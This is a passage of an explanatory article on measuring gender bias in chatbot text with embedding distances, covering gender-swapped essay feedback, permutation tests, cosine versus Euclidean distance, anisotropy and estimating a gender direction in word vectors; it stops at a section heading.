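# Measuring gender bias in language-model text with embedding distances: cosine, Euclidean and the gender direction

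## What is being measured: text turned into vectors, and gender bias

Researchers often test whether a language model treats men and women differently by sending it the same request twice and changing only the gender. For example, a teacher might ask a chatbot for feedback on a student's essay about a friend who dreams of becoming a "seagoing cowboy", then change "he" to "she" and "cowboy" to "cowgirl" and ask again. The second piece of feedback would differ from the first, as two answers from a chatbot nearly always do. The teacher could read both versions for one essay, but for six hundred essays and half a dozen chatbots would want one number per pair for how much the feedback changed.

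Embedding distance measures how much two pieces of feedback differ. A second piece of software turns each one into a long list of numbers, and a formula gives the distance between the two lists. The method takes little compute and works on almost any text, but it is much less settled whether the result should be called gender bias.

### Embeddings and the models that make them

An embedding is a list of numbers, also called a vector, that represents a word or a text. Developers train embedding models to give words and texts with similar meanings vectors that are close together. If each vector had only two numbers, one could plot it as a point on paper and measure the distance between points with a ruler. Real embeddings are much longer. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Vector embeddings*, the company's smaller third-generation model returns 1,536 numbers per text by default, and its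 larger one returns 3,072.

The oldest kind of embedding in common use is the word embedding, which gives every word one vector, learned from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Averaging the word vectors gives a vector for a whole passage, but the average loses word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same vector. A sentence embedding represents the whole sentence or passage at once.

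Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, showed how much training matters. They started with BERT, an existing language network, and averaged its output into one vector per sentence. On seven sets of sentence pairs that people had rated for relatedness, the similarity of these vectors correlated with the ratings at only 0.55 on average. Averaging older word vectors did better, at 0.61. Reimers and Gurevych then trained the network further on about a million sentence pairs labelled as contradiction, entailment or neither, and the larger version of their model reached 0.77. With this training, closeness between embeddings is a fairly good approximation to human judgement, but the raters were judging relatedness of meaning, not tone or respect.

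Research on gender in embeddings began with word vectors. Word2vec, a widely used word-embedding model, appeared in 2013, and by 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues had shown that it carried gender stereotypes about occupations. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology, 54 of which dealt with embeddings. Sentence encoders also existed by then, but Sentence-BERT made large comparisons practical by cutting the time needed to find the closest pair among 10,000 sentences from about 65 hours with BERT to about 5 seconds. *Defining and Evaluating Fair Natural Language Generation* (Yeo and Chen, 2020) applied methods developed for word vectors to text written by language models. Researchers now embed whole open-ended answers from chatbots.

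Early work tested embeddings themselves for gender bias, whereas the teacher uses them to measure bias in a chatbot's text. The embedding model and the chatbot are usually separate systems. OpenAI sells its embedding models as standalone products, and according to the guide, the third-generation ones lack information about events after September 2021, even if the chatbot has it.

A measured difference therefore depends on both systems, and an experiment by Yeo and Chen suggests how much. They had GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, complete prompts such as "She works as" and "He works as", then used word2vec to score how female-leaning the profession in each completion was. The scores averaged 0.096 after female prompts and 0.009 after male ones. When they repeated the analysis with a version of word2vec that had been processed to remove gender stereotypes, the averages were 0.040 and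 0.018. Changing only the word2vec version shrank the gap by about three quarters.

### From a pair of essays to a test result

In *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026) made the teacher's comparison on a large scale, using a procedure typical of the method.

1. Build the gender-swapped pairs. Du and colleagues took 600 student essays containing gendered words and exchanged those words using a list of 192 word pairs, such as "he" and "she". They checked the results by hand for sense and grammar. In a second experiment they left the essay alone and stated the student's gender in the prompt.
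2. Generate the outputs. Each version of the essay goes to the language model with the same request for feedback. Du and colleagues also sent 300 unaltered essays through again, to see how much feedback varies when nothing has changed.
3. Embed the outputs. One embedding model, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, converted the feedback from all six language models in the study into vectors.
4. Compute a distance for each pair. Du and colleagues used cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors, and Euclidean distance, the length of the straight line between them.
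5. Test whether the average distance is larger than chance would produce, and report how large the effect is.

Bouchard (2024) uses a variation on this method in *Bring Your Own Prompts*, averaging the cosine similarity of the two outputs over all pairs and calling the result counterfactual cosine similarity. It is one of several scores in langfair, a free software library that also swaps the words automatically.

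The first step requires decisions about what "only the gender" means. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that sort emergency patients by urgency, changes the patient's gender and first name together and keeps the complaint, vital signs, medical history, medications and allergies fixed. It also includes versions that change only the gender or only the name, since a name may carry information besides gender. The auditors built no pair for 22 of the cases, including pregnancies and prostate complaints, because the swapped patient would have been medically implausible.

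### Chance and size

Some distance appears even when the teacher changes nothing, because a chatbot's wording is partly random. A permutation test is one way to check whether a result exceeds this random variation. Suppose that feedback on three essays moved by 0.20, 0.22 and 0.24 after a gender swap, while feedback on three other essays moved by 0.15, 0.16 and 0.17 when the teacher simply asked again. The averages differ by 0.06. If the swap had no effect, the labels "swapped" and "repeated" would be arbitrary, and the six numbers could be split into two labeled groups of three in 20 ways. Only the real grouping puts the "swapped" average at least 0.06 above the other, so the probability of a difference that large by chance is 1 in 20. This probability is the p-value, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

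Hundreds of texts can be grouped in too many ways to list, so a computer draws a few thousand groupings at random. Du and colleagues drew 5,000. They pooled the feedback texts on original and swapped essays, and for each draw they split the pool at random into two equal groups and recomputed the average distance, rather than shuffling distances they had already computed.

With enough essays, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant, so a small p-value does not mean a large effect. Cohen's d measures the size of the effect by dividing the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the individual values spread. If distances average 0.17 after a swap and 0.16 after a plain repeat, and the standard deviation within each group is 0.02, then d is 0.01 divided by 0.02, or 0.5. For bell-shaped data, the two groups would still overlap a great deal,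 with a randomly chosen "swapped" distance exceeding a randomly chosen "repeated" one about 64% of the time.

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls these values arbitrary and recommends comparing an effect with others in the same literature. His example is an intervention that reliably lowers suicide rates with a d of only 0.1. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* notes that Jacob Cohen, who proposed the thresholds, also thought of them as rough guidelines. Embedding distances are harder still to interpret because nobody experiences a distance directly. A d of 0.5 gives the size of the shift relative to the usual spread, but doesn't show whether a student would notice it.

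### Three things called bias

Blodgett and colleagues found that papers on bias in language technology often don't explain which system behaviours are harmful, to whom and why, and that papers on the same task can mean different things by "bias". At least three meanings could apply to the teacher's two pieces of feedback.

The broadest is any difference that the change of gender caused. Its formal ancestor is counterfactual fairness. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed that a decision about someone is fair if it would have come out the same had that person belonged to another group. Their setting was prediction, for example of success in law school, where "the same" has an obvious meaning. With open-ended text it does not. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, a paper mostly from Meta, offer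 this version:

P(H(Y) = h | x) ≈ P(H(Y) = h | x′)

Here x and x′ are the two prompts, Y is the response, and H(Y) is its substance: the conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. Any substance h should be about equally likely under either prompt, but the wording may differ freely.

Demir and colleagues concede that H has no general form for open-ended text, and in training they replace it with a score from a separate model that rates the quality of responses. An embedding could also replace H, but it is cruder than the definition calls for, because it still reflects some of the wording that H is supposed to discard.

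The formula also compares probabilities, so a single pair of answers cannot show whether a model is biased. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from OpenAI's ChatGPT. A user asks for 5 project ideas in "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT used both meanings, but how often it used each depended on which of two names the user had. When the researchers changed "5" to "some" in the request, the proportions became the same for both names.

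Even a perfect score on this test would rule out only some kinds of gender bias. Swapping words in a boy's finished essay does not produce the essay a girl would have written, and Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that varying names misses biases tied to the topics and writing styles of different groups. A perfect score also does not show that the responses are good. Yeo and Chen observe that a system that returns the same sentence for every prompt is fair by their definition, which is similar to this one.

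In a narrower sense, bias is a difference that follows a stereotype. If the "she" essay earns praise for enthusiasm and the "he" essay for its argument, the difference has a direction and a recognisable social pattern. A person or a model has to read the text to detect that. Eloundou and colleagues used a language model, whose gender ratings agreed closely with those of human raters. They counted how often a pair of answers fitted a harmful stereotype and subtracted how often it fitted the reverse, so that random variation would cancel out. The resulting rate was below 0.1% over random English prompts, but it exceeded 2% for story-writing in the oldest model they tested.

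Bias can also mean a difference that harms someone. Blodgett and colleagues separate allocational harms, where a system distributes opportunities or resources unfairly, from representational harms, where it demeans a group or portrays it less favourably. They count stereotyping itself as a harm, so stereotyped differences and harmful ones overlap. But a difference can do harm without following a stereotype, for instance if one student gets less accurate advice. Few of the 146 papers measured allocational harms. Thirty gave them as a motive, and only four proposed a technique that addressed them. Eloundou and colleagues say they cannot determine the real-world effects of the differences they found.

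Some differences between genders are legitimate. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) give the example of the American military draft, which applies only to men, so a correct answer about it has to depend on gender. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 assumed groups should be treated alike. Bouchard likewise accepts that clinical advice may legitimately vary with gender, while a summary should not. It seems that a student's gender should not affect essay feedback, but that is a judgement about the task and cannot be made by measuring distances.

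An embedding distance measures at most the first of these things, a difference caused by gender. It is never negative and is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which student got warmer comments or which got worse ones. *Compared to What* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) describes its own gender-swap tests as measuring "sensitivity, not appropriateness", and the same is true of embedding distances. Du and colleagues define gender bias as "systematic preferences or prejudices towards one gender over others", which is much more than a distance can measure, so they also read samples of the feedback.

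The distance also reflects differences that few people would call bias. GPT-4o mini, one of the language models in the study, generated feedback on a swapped essay that mentioned the writer's passion for "the Seagoing Cowgirls". The feedback was repeating the essay's own subject, as a good teacher might, but the changed word still changes the embedding.

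## Cosine and Euclidean distance: what each measures and when they agree

Once both pieces of feedback are vectors, the teacher still needs a formula for the distance between them. The common choices are cosine distance and Euclidean distance, and studies often report both. When all the vectors have length 1, as OpenAI's embeddings do, each distance can be calculated from the other, so reporting both adds no information.

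### The two formulas

Write u and v for the two vectors and |u| for the length of u, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Write u·v for their dot product: multiply the matching entries and add up the results. Then

cosine distance = 1 − (u·v) / (|u| |v|)

Euclidean distance = |u − v| = √[(u₁ − v₁)² + (u₂ − v₂)² + …]

The fraction in the first formula is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, or their cosine similarity. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so cosine distance runs from 0 to 2.

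The vectors (1, 0) and (3, 0) point the same way, so their cosine distance is 0, but their tips are 2 apart, so their Euclidean distance is 2. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) both have length 1. Their dot product is 0.6, so their cosine distance is 0.4. Their Euclidean distance is √(0.4² + 0.8²) = √0.8, or about 0.894. The second pair is therefore further apart than the first by cosine distance but closer together by Euclidean distance.

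Du and colleagues explain the difference in the usual way: cosine distance captures drift in direction, and Euclidean distance captures "absolute displacement". A little algebra makes this exact. For any two vectors,

|u − v|² = (|u| − |v|)² + 2 |u| |v| × cosine distance

The first term depends only on the difference in length, and the second is zero when the vectors point the same way. In the first pair above, the whole squared distance of 4 comes from length, while the 0.8 in the second pair comes entirely from direction. Euclidean distance therefore combines the angle, which cosine distance already measures, with the vectors' lengths.

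### One measurement on vectors of length 1

If both vectors have length 1, the first term is zero and the formula shrinks to

|u − v|² = 2 × cosine distance

For vectors of length 1, Euclidean distance is the square root of twice the cosine distance. A larger number has a larger square root, so the two measures rank any set of vector pairs in the same order. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) describes cosine distance on these vectors as another form of Euclidean distance, not an approximation to it.

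OpenAI scales its embeddings to length 1 and tells developers that cosine and Euclidean distance will therefore give identical rankings. It recommends cosine but says the choice "typically doesn't matter much". According to OpenAI's *Embeddings FAQ*, the vectors keep length 1 when a developer shortens them with the built-in setting, but anyone who removes numbers from the end by hand has to rescale the result to length 1.

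Tests on real text are consistent with the algebra. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) compared nineteen formulas on nineteen models and seven sets of labelled sentence pairs. On models whose vectors spread out evenly, replacing cosine with Euclidean distance changed the average correlation with the labels by only 0.0002.

On unit-normalised vectors, getting the same answer from both measures therefore does not independently confirm a finding. Du and colleagues described their consistent results across the two measures as "confirming the robustness of findings", but they used one of OpenAI's embedding models, which return unit-normalised vectors, so nearly all of that agreement follows from the arithmetic.

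Their published numbers show it. When GPT-5 mini commented twice on the same unaltered essays, the average cosine distance between the two sets of feedback was 0.161, which implies a Euclidean distance of about √0.322, or 0.567. In the experiment that replaced male words with female ones, the average cosine distance was 0.0094 above the average after random shuffling. Adding 0.0094 to 0.161 and converting again gives 0.584, so Euclidean distance should rise by about 0.016. Du and colleagues report 0.0175. The same calculation works for all six language models:

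| Language model | Cosine distance, unaltered essays | Rise in cosine distance, male-to-female swap | Rise in Euclidean distance implied by the identity | Rise in Euclidean distance reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.1610 | 0.0094 | 0.0163 | 0.0175 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.1590 | 0.0091 | 0.0159 | 0.0173 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.1514 | 0.0084 | 0.0151 | 0.0169 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen | 0.1512 | 0.0076 | 0.0137 | 0.0141 |
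| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2050 | 0.0107 | 0.0165 | 0.0177 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.1766 | 0.0075 | 0.0125 | 0.0141 |

The predictions are 3% to 11% too low. One reason may be the starting level, which comes from the unaltered essays because the main results table gives only the rises. Another is that the average of several square roots is not the square root of the average. For example, two pairs of texts with cosine distances of 0.02 and 0.32 have Euclidean distances of 0.2 and 0.8, which average 0.5. Two pairs that both have a cosine distance of 0.125 also average 0.5 in Euclidean distance, but the first two pairs have a higher average cosine distance, at 0.17.

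Pairs that start close together also gain more Euclidean distance from the same rise in cosine distance. A rise in cosine distance from 0.02 to 0.03 adds 0.045 to the Euclidean distance, while a rise from 0.32 to 0.33 adds only 0.012. If cosine distance rises by the same amount for every pair, the average Euclidean distance will rise by more than we would calculate from the cosine average, and the errors in the table are all in that direction.

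Taking the square root can also move a p-value across the 0.05 threshold. For the opposite swap, from female words to male ones, the cosine test gave p-values of 0.062 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.061 for Llama-3-8B, while the Euclidean test gave 0.046 and 0.048. Euclidean distance therefore produced two more results below 0.05 from the same feedback and embeddings. Averaging squared Euclidean distances would remove the discrepancy, because the average cosine similarity of unit-normalised vectors is exactly one minus half their average squared distance (Liu and Shu, 2026, *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*).

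The identity is more useful for catching errors. For GPT-4o mini and the female-to-male swap, Du and colleagues report a change of −0.0013 in cosine distance and −0.0005 in Euclidean distance. At distances of this size, a Euclidean change of −0.0005 should correspond to a cosine change of about −0.0003, so −0.0013 is probably a misprint.

In the experiment that stated the student's gender in the prompt, a third measure, Mahalanobis distance, gave results consistent with the other two. Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to directions in which the vectors vary a lot. It is not a fixed function of the cosine, so the agreement provides some additional evidence, but all three measures rely on the same embedding model.

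### Vectors of different lengths

The two measures can rank pairs of vectors differently when the vectors are not scaled to length 1. The main examples of such vectors are hidden states, which a language model computes internally for each token (a word or piece of a word) as it processes text.

In *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) wanted to find out whether extra training had made a language model more biased against social groups, without generating and grading thousands of answers. They averaged the hidden states of the model's final layer to get one vector per sentence, and defined cosine similarity and Euclidean distance on those vectors with the formulas above.

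Jeliński and colleagues used both cosine and Euclidean distance, for different purposes. Extra training reshapes the embedding space, so vectors from before and after it are not directly comparable. To make them comparable, the team represented each sentence as a list of its cosine similarities to 1,000 fixed reference sentences. In both models, a given entry in the list measures how close the sentence is to the same reference sentence.

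They used Euclidean distance to compare two of these lists. The entries were already cosines, and taking the cosine again would have measured the similarity of two similarity profiles, which has no direct geometric meaning. The choice matters because the lists, treated as vectors, do not have length 1. Suppose there were two reference sentences, and one text had similarities of (0.2, 0.2) to them while another had (0.8, 0.8). Only the second text is close to the references, yet the cosine distance between the lists is 0, while the Euclidean distance is 0.85.

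Length can also carry information unrelated to a text's meaning, and the best-known example is word frequency. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier findings that a language model's vectors for common tokens are shorter than those for rare ones. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026), however, reports a more complicated pattern early in the training of OLMo-1B, an open language model. The vectors that the model uses to predict the next token get longer as frequency rises to about 10,000 occurrences, then get shorter for the most common tokens.

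Vector length also depends on part of speech. *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (2025) describes word vectors designed for averaging into sentence vectors. Nouns and proper nouns have the longest vectors, and common words tend to have shorter ones. This is sensible for finding a sentence's topic, since "cowboy" is more informative than "the". But "cowgirl" is rarer than "cowboy", and if its raw vector is longer for that reason, Euclidean distance will count the difference in frequency as part of the difference in gender.

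Cosine distance ignores vector length, which seems to do little harm when comparing meanings. In Parupudi's tests, the plain dot product, which grows with the length of both vectors, performed worst of the nineteen formulas.

Cosine ignores vector length, but word frequency still affects it because frequency also changes the angles between vectors. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) tested this in BERT with about 5,400 pairs of sentences that shared a word. Experts had already marked whether the word meant the same thing in both. Zhou and colleagues then chose the cosine cut-off that best reproduced those judgements. Among pairs sharing one of the most frequent words, the experts had marked 54% as having the same meaning, but only 25% had a cosine above the cut-off.

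Zhou and colleagues trace this to how widely a word's vectors scatter. BERT gives a word a different vector in every sentence, and across 39,621 words, the more frequent a word was in the training data, the larger the region its vectors occupied. The angle between the vectors for two uses of a common word is therefore likely to be wider, even when a person would see no difference in meaning. A simple correction for frequency hardly improved predictions of human ratings. The finding concerns single words in an older model and may not hold for embeddings of whole passages, but "he" and "she" are the kind of very common word it applies to.

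### What a cosine value depends on

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) argued in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that cosine values can be arbitrary. They studied a type of model common in recommender systems. It learns a vector for each user and each item, such as a film, and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors.

Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has (2, 4). The predicted scores are 6 and −2, and the cosine similarity between the films is 0. If we multiply the first entry of every film's vector by 3 and divide the first entry of every user's vector by 3, the films become (3, 1) and (3, −1) and the user becomes (2/3, 4). The predicted scores are still 6 and −2, but the cosine similarity between the films is 0.8.

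Under one common training objective, both versions are equally good solutions, so the data give no reason to prefer 0 to 0.8. Steck and colleagues found an extreme case in which a permitted rescaling makes every item completely dissimilar to every other. Under a second common objective, the solution is unique, though they leave open whether its cosines are the best measure of similarity. Their proofs cover only linear models, and their experiment used simulated data. They expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems but did not test any.

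The problem arises because the model learns from dot products and someone later computes cosines. Steck and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, training on cosine from the start, as developers of many text-embedding models now do. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* replies that the problem is real but disappears once training keeps every vector at length 1. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) argues more generally that a cosine always depends on the choice of coordinates, because stretching or skewing a space can change every cosine while preserving all the information in the space.

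The reply seems right for a single embedding model, where training on cosine determines the coordinates, but it does not make values comparable between models. Liu and Shu embedded the same Reddit comments about politics with three models and scaled all the vectors to length 1. The average cosine similarity of two random comments was 0.111 with mpnet, 0.520 with BGE and 0.924 with DeBERTa. The first two are embedding models trained to compare sentences, while DeBERTa is a general language model without that training. A cosine distance of 0.16 would be less than a fifth of the average distance between random comments with mpnet, a third of it with BGE and about twice it with DeBERTa. A cosine distance therefore means little without knowing how far apart unrelated texts are in the same model.

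### Crowded vectors

DeBERTa's high figure is an example of anisotropy, meaning that the vectors crowd into a narrow cone. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1), for instance, have opposite second entries, but their large shared first entry gives them a cosine similarity of 0.98. Subtracting the shared part, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine similarity of −1. The Euclidean distance is 2 before and after, because subtracting the same vector from both doesn't change the difference between them.

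By 2021 researchers knew that language models' internal vectors crowded together like this. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that a handful of entries, which they called rogue dimensions, were responsible. In two layers of the language model XLNet, one entry out of 768 supplied over 99% of the average cosine similarity between random words. In one layer of BERT, removing one entry changed the similarities between words so much that the old cosines explained under 5% of the variation in the new ones. Euclidean distance had a similar weakness, because the rogue entries also varied more than the rest. Word2vec had no dominant entry. Timkey and van Schijndel got better agreement with human judgements by standardising the vectors, which means shifting and scaling each entry to have an average of 0 and the same spread.

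Some recent models still have crowded vectors. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) introduces a Turkish language model whose raw vectors have an average cosine similarity of 0.98 for random sentences, and two other Turkish models in its comparison exceed 0.92. Parupudi found that nine of the nineteen models were crowded, the worst being GPT-2, with 41% of its variation in a single entry. Cosine similarity correlated with the labels at 0.324 on average in the crowded models and 0.602 in the others. Removing the ten most dominant directions raised the crowded models' average correlation to 0.417 but slightly worsened the results for the others.

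Developers had trained nearly all the well-spread models to compare texts, but E5-Mistral, a large embedding model with that kind of training, was still crowded. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, tested recent models that accept an instruction along with the text. They scored how evenly each model spread 10,000 Wikipedia texts, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the largest, gte-Qwen2, scored about 0.08 with an instruction to judge similarity and 0.005 with an instruction to classify. The shape of the space, and so the meaning of a given distance, can therefore depend on an instruction that a study may not report. Neither Parupudi nor Tsukagoshi and Sasano list any of OpenAI's embedding models among those tested, so this evidence is indirect for the essay-feedback study.

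The obvious repair, subtracting the average vector and scaling everything back to length 1, can reverse a result. Liu and Shu tried it on 293 short stories from an earlier experiment, in which writers given an idea by an AI wrote stories more similar to one another than unaided writers did. This effect appeared with all three models on raw embeddings but reversed with all three after the repair. The AI-assisted stories were closer to the overall average, so subtracting the average left them with short vectors, and stretching these back to length 1 magnified what was mostly noise. The same error could occur in a study of gender if feedback for one gender is more generic.

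Text length can also affect cosine similarity, by an amount that depends on the embedding model. Liu and Shu cut 20,000 long comments to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. From the shortest version to the longest, average cosine similarity between comments rose from 0.904 to 0.968 with DeBERTa and from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE. With mpnet it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) also found little effect in the embedding model it tested, where no single entry in the embedding was strongly correlated with text length. So if a chatbot writes longer comments for one gender, length alone may change the measured distance.

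Even without these distortions, the distance between two vectors may be a poor guide to whether they contain similar information. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, compared several vectors from the same model for the same sentence, such as the average over all its tokens and the vector of a special summary token. In the ELECTRA model, these two vectors were almost at right angles yet gave similar results on a benchmark of 216 language tasks, while in RoBERTa they were very close but performed quite differently. This is a reason to doubt the general assumption that close vectors contain similar information, but it doesn't directly test the gender-swap method, which compares two texts represented in the same way rather than one sentence represented in two ways.

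### A distance has no sign

Even if the teacher could set all these problems aside, the distance would not show which way the feedback had moved, and it would combine every kind of change into one number. Splitting the distance into two parts makes both limits clear.

Let g be a vector of length 1 that points along the gender direction, which researchers estimate from gender pairs such as she and he. The change in the feedback is v − u, and its projection onto g is the number a = (v − u)·g. Everything else in the change is at right angles to g. If r is the length of that remainder, Pythagoras' theorem gives

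|u − v|² = a² + r²

Suppose the cosine distance is 0.16, about what Du and colleagues found between two sets of feedback on unaltered essays, and suppose for illustration that a, the difference along the gender direction, is 0.1. The squared Euclidean distance is then 0.32, and the gender part is 0.1², or 0.01, which is about 3% of the total. The other 97% comes from differences in content, wording and anything else the embedding reflects. Without the gender part, the cosine distance would be 0.155.

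Squaring makes small components contribute very little to the distance. If a were 0.05, gender would account for less than 1% of the squared distance, and if a were 0.2, for 12.5%. With GPT-5 mini, a gender swap raises the cosine distance by 0.0094. For the gender direction alone to produce that rise, a would have to increase from zero to about 0.14. But the same rise could occur with a at zero if the chatbot had commented on a different paragraph.

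Squaring also removes the sign. A shift of 0.1 towards the female end and a shift of 0.1 towards the male end each add 0.01 to the squared distance. If half of the essays' feedback moved each way, the average distance would be the same as if all of it had moved one way. The average of a would be 0 in the first case and 0.1 or −0.1 in the second, so a signed score can distinguish a consistent shift towards one gender from shifts that cancel out.

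Liu and Shu made a similar split on real data, though not along gender. They divided the average similarity of their Reddit comments exactly into contributions from perpendicular directions. A single direction accounted for 99.9% of the total with DeBERTa and 94.4% with mpnet. A change along any other direction, including gender, would barely have changed the average.

A simple signed score can show which of two groups of words a vector is closer to. In *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data*, Minot, Cheney and colleagues (2021) used BERT to find gendered language in patient notes. They warned that the absolute size of BERT's cosines can be "somewhat arbitrary", so they also ranked the words and subtracted each word's similarity to a cluster of male terms from its similarity to a cluster of female terms. The subtraction cancels any crowding that inflates both similarities equally,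 and a positive result means the word leans female.

Jeliński and colleagues used the same idea, with positive and negative sentences instead of female and male words. For each social group, they measured how much closer sentences about the group were to positive statements ("This person is trustworthy.") than to negative ones, then subtracted the model's score from before its extra training. A negative result means the group moved towards the negative statements. They compared these shifts with changes in bias in the models' text, as scored by three outside benchmarks. The shifts and the changes in bias were significantly correlated in 15 of 18 settings, across three model families and two training methods.

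Jeliński and colleagues also tried an undirected score, which measured how far a model's vectors had moved but not in which direction. On one benchmark with Llama models, the undirected score correctly ranked a version that had become more biased above one that had not 86% of the time, compared with 96% for the signed score and 50% for guessing. The undirected score did well, but the test included versions that the researchers had deliberately trained on harmful material, so large movements and added bias may have occurred together more often than usual. They call even the signed score a proxy, because a change in how a model represents a group is not in itself discriminatory behaviour.

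## Do gendered word pairs share one direction?

The calculation with g assumed that one direction in an embedding space represents gender. This idea comes from arithmetic on word vectors. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", as expected if "king" and "queen" differ in the same way as "man" and "woman". If every gendered pair differed in that way, subtracting one word's vector from the other's in any pair would give the gender direction.

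In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) set out the method that much later work uses to estimate the gender direction. They took public word2vec vectors trained on Google News articles, with 300 numbers per word. They scaled every vector to length 1 and kept 26,377 common lower-case words and phrases.

### What single pairs predict

Bolukbasi and colleagues first tested ten gender pairs separately. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, suggested words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and words with a gender stereotype, such as "sewing" or "football". For each list, the researchers kept the 50 female and 50 male words suggested most often. They then labelled a word female if its vector was closer to "she" than to "he", and did the same with the other nine pairs. For vectors of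 length 1, this is the same as checking the sign of the word's projection onto the difference between "she" and "he".

| Pair | Correct on definitional words | Correct on stereotyped words |
|---|---|---|
| she–he | 92% | 89% |
| her–his | 84% | 87% |
| woman–man | 90% | 83% |
| Mary–John | 75% | 87% |
| herself–himself | 93% | 89% |
| daughter–son | 93% | 91% |
| mother–father | 91% | 85% |
| gal–guy | 85% | 85% |
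| girl–boy | 90% | 86% |
| female–male | 84% | 75% |

Guessing would score 50%, so every pair contains a good deal of information about gender. However, the test words were easy, because they were the first that came to many people's minds.

Ten workers rated each occupation as stereotypically female, male or neutral, and the researchers compared these ratings with each word's projection onto the she–he difference. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" lay furthest towards "she", and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" furthest towards "he". The rank correlation with the ratings was 0.51, so the projections followed popular stereotypes but left most of the variation in the ratings unexplained. The researchers then repeated the projection with GloVe, a different embedding method trained on web pages. The two orderings of occupations had a rank correlation of 0.81, so the ordering is not specific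 to one algorithm or one collection of news. Both correlations use only the she–he pair, so they do not directly test whether all ten pairs share a direction.

### Estimating the shared direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues report that the ten differences are "not parallel in practice", and give three reasons. Some pairs have their own associations, such as "grandmother" with babysitting. Some words have other meanings, such as to "man" a station or "grandfather" a regulation. How often words occur together also varies randomly in any finite collection of text.

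They used principal component analysis to find what the pairs have in common. This technique finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the next most variation, and so on. Each direction is called a component, and its share of the total variation shows how dominant it is. The procedure for gender has four steps.

1. For each pair, find the midpoint μ, which is the average of the two word vectors x and y.
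2. Subtract the midpoint from both words. This leaves half the difference, (x − y)/2, for one word and the same vector with its sign reversed for the other.
3. Combine the twenty half-differences into one matrix, C = Σ (w − μ)ᵀ(w − μ) / 2, where the sum runs over both words w of every pair. The matrix records how much the half-differences vary along every direction.
4. Take the leading component of C, scaled to length 1. This is g. Its sign is arbitrary, so the user decides which end to call female.

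The second step is easy to get wrong. Suppose word vectors had only two numbers, the first for gender and the second for topic, and were not scaled to length 1. Let "she" be (1, 5.5) and "he" (−1, 4.5); "mother" (1, −0.5) and "father" (−1, 0.5); and "girl" (1, −5) and "boy" (−1, −5).

Running the analysis on these six vectors unchanged would pick out topic, which accounts for 101 of the 107 units of total squared length. Subtracting each pair's midpoint removes most of the topic and leaves (1, 0.5), (1, −0.5) and (1, 0), along with their negatives. Gender now accounts for 6 of the remaining 7 units, and the leading component is (1, 0), the gender direction.

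Suppose someone first computes the three differences, (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0), and then runs them through an ordinary statistics program. Such programs usually subtract the average before finding the components. The average here is (2, 0), which is the part the pairs share. Subtracting it leaves (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0), so the leading component is topic, with 100% of the variation, and gender has been removed. If all the differences had the same direction and length, subtracting the average would leave only zeros.

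Later descriptions avoid this problem in different ways. *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding* (Sugino and Itoh, 2025) subtracts the midpoints when applying the method to Japanese. *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings* (Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues, 2019) includes every difference twice, once with its sign reversed, so the average is already zero. *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi, 2026) assumes that the differences average to zero across pairs. Taken literally, this would mean that the pairs have no shared direction, but the paper's formula uses the raw differences and so preserves the shared direction.

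### How much the pairs share

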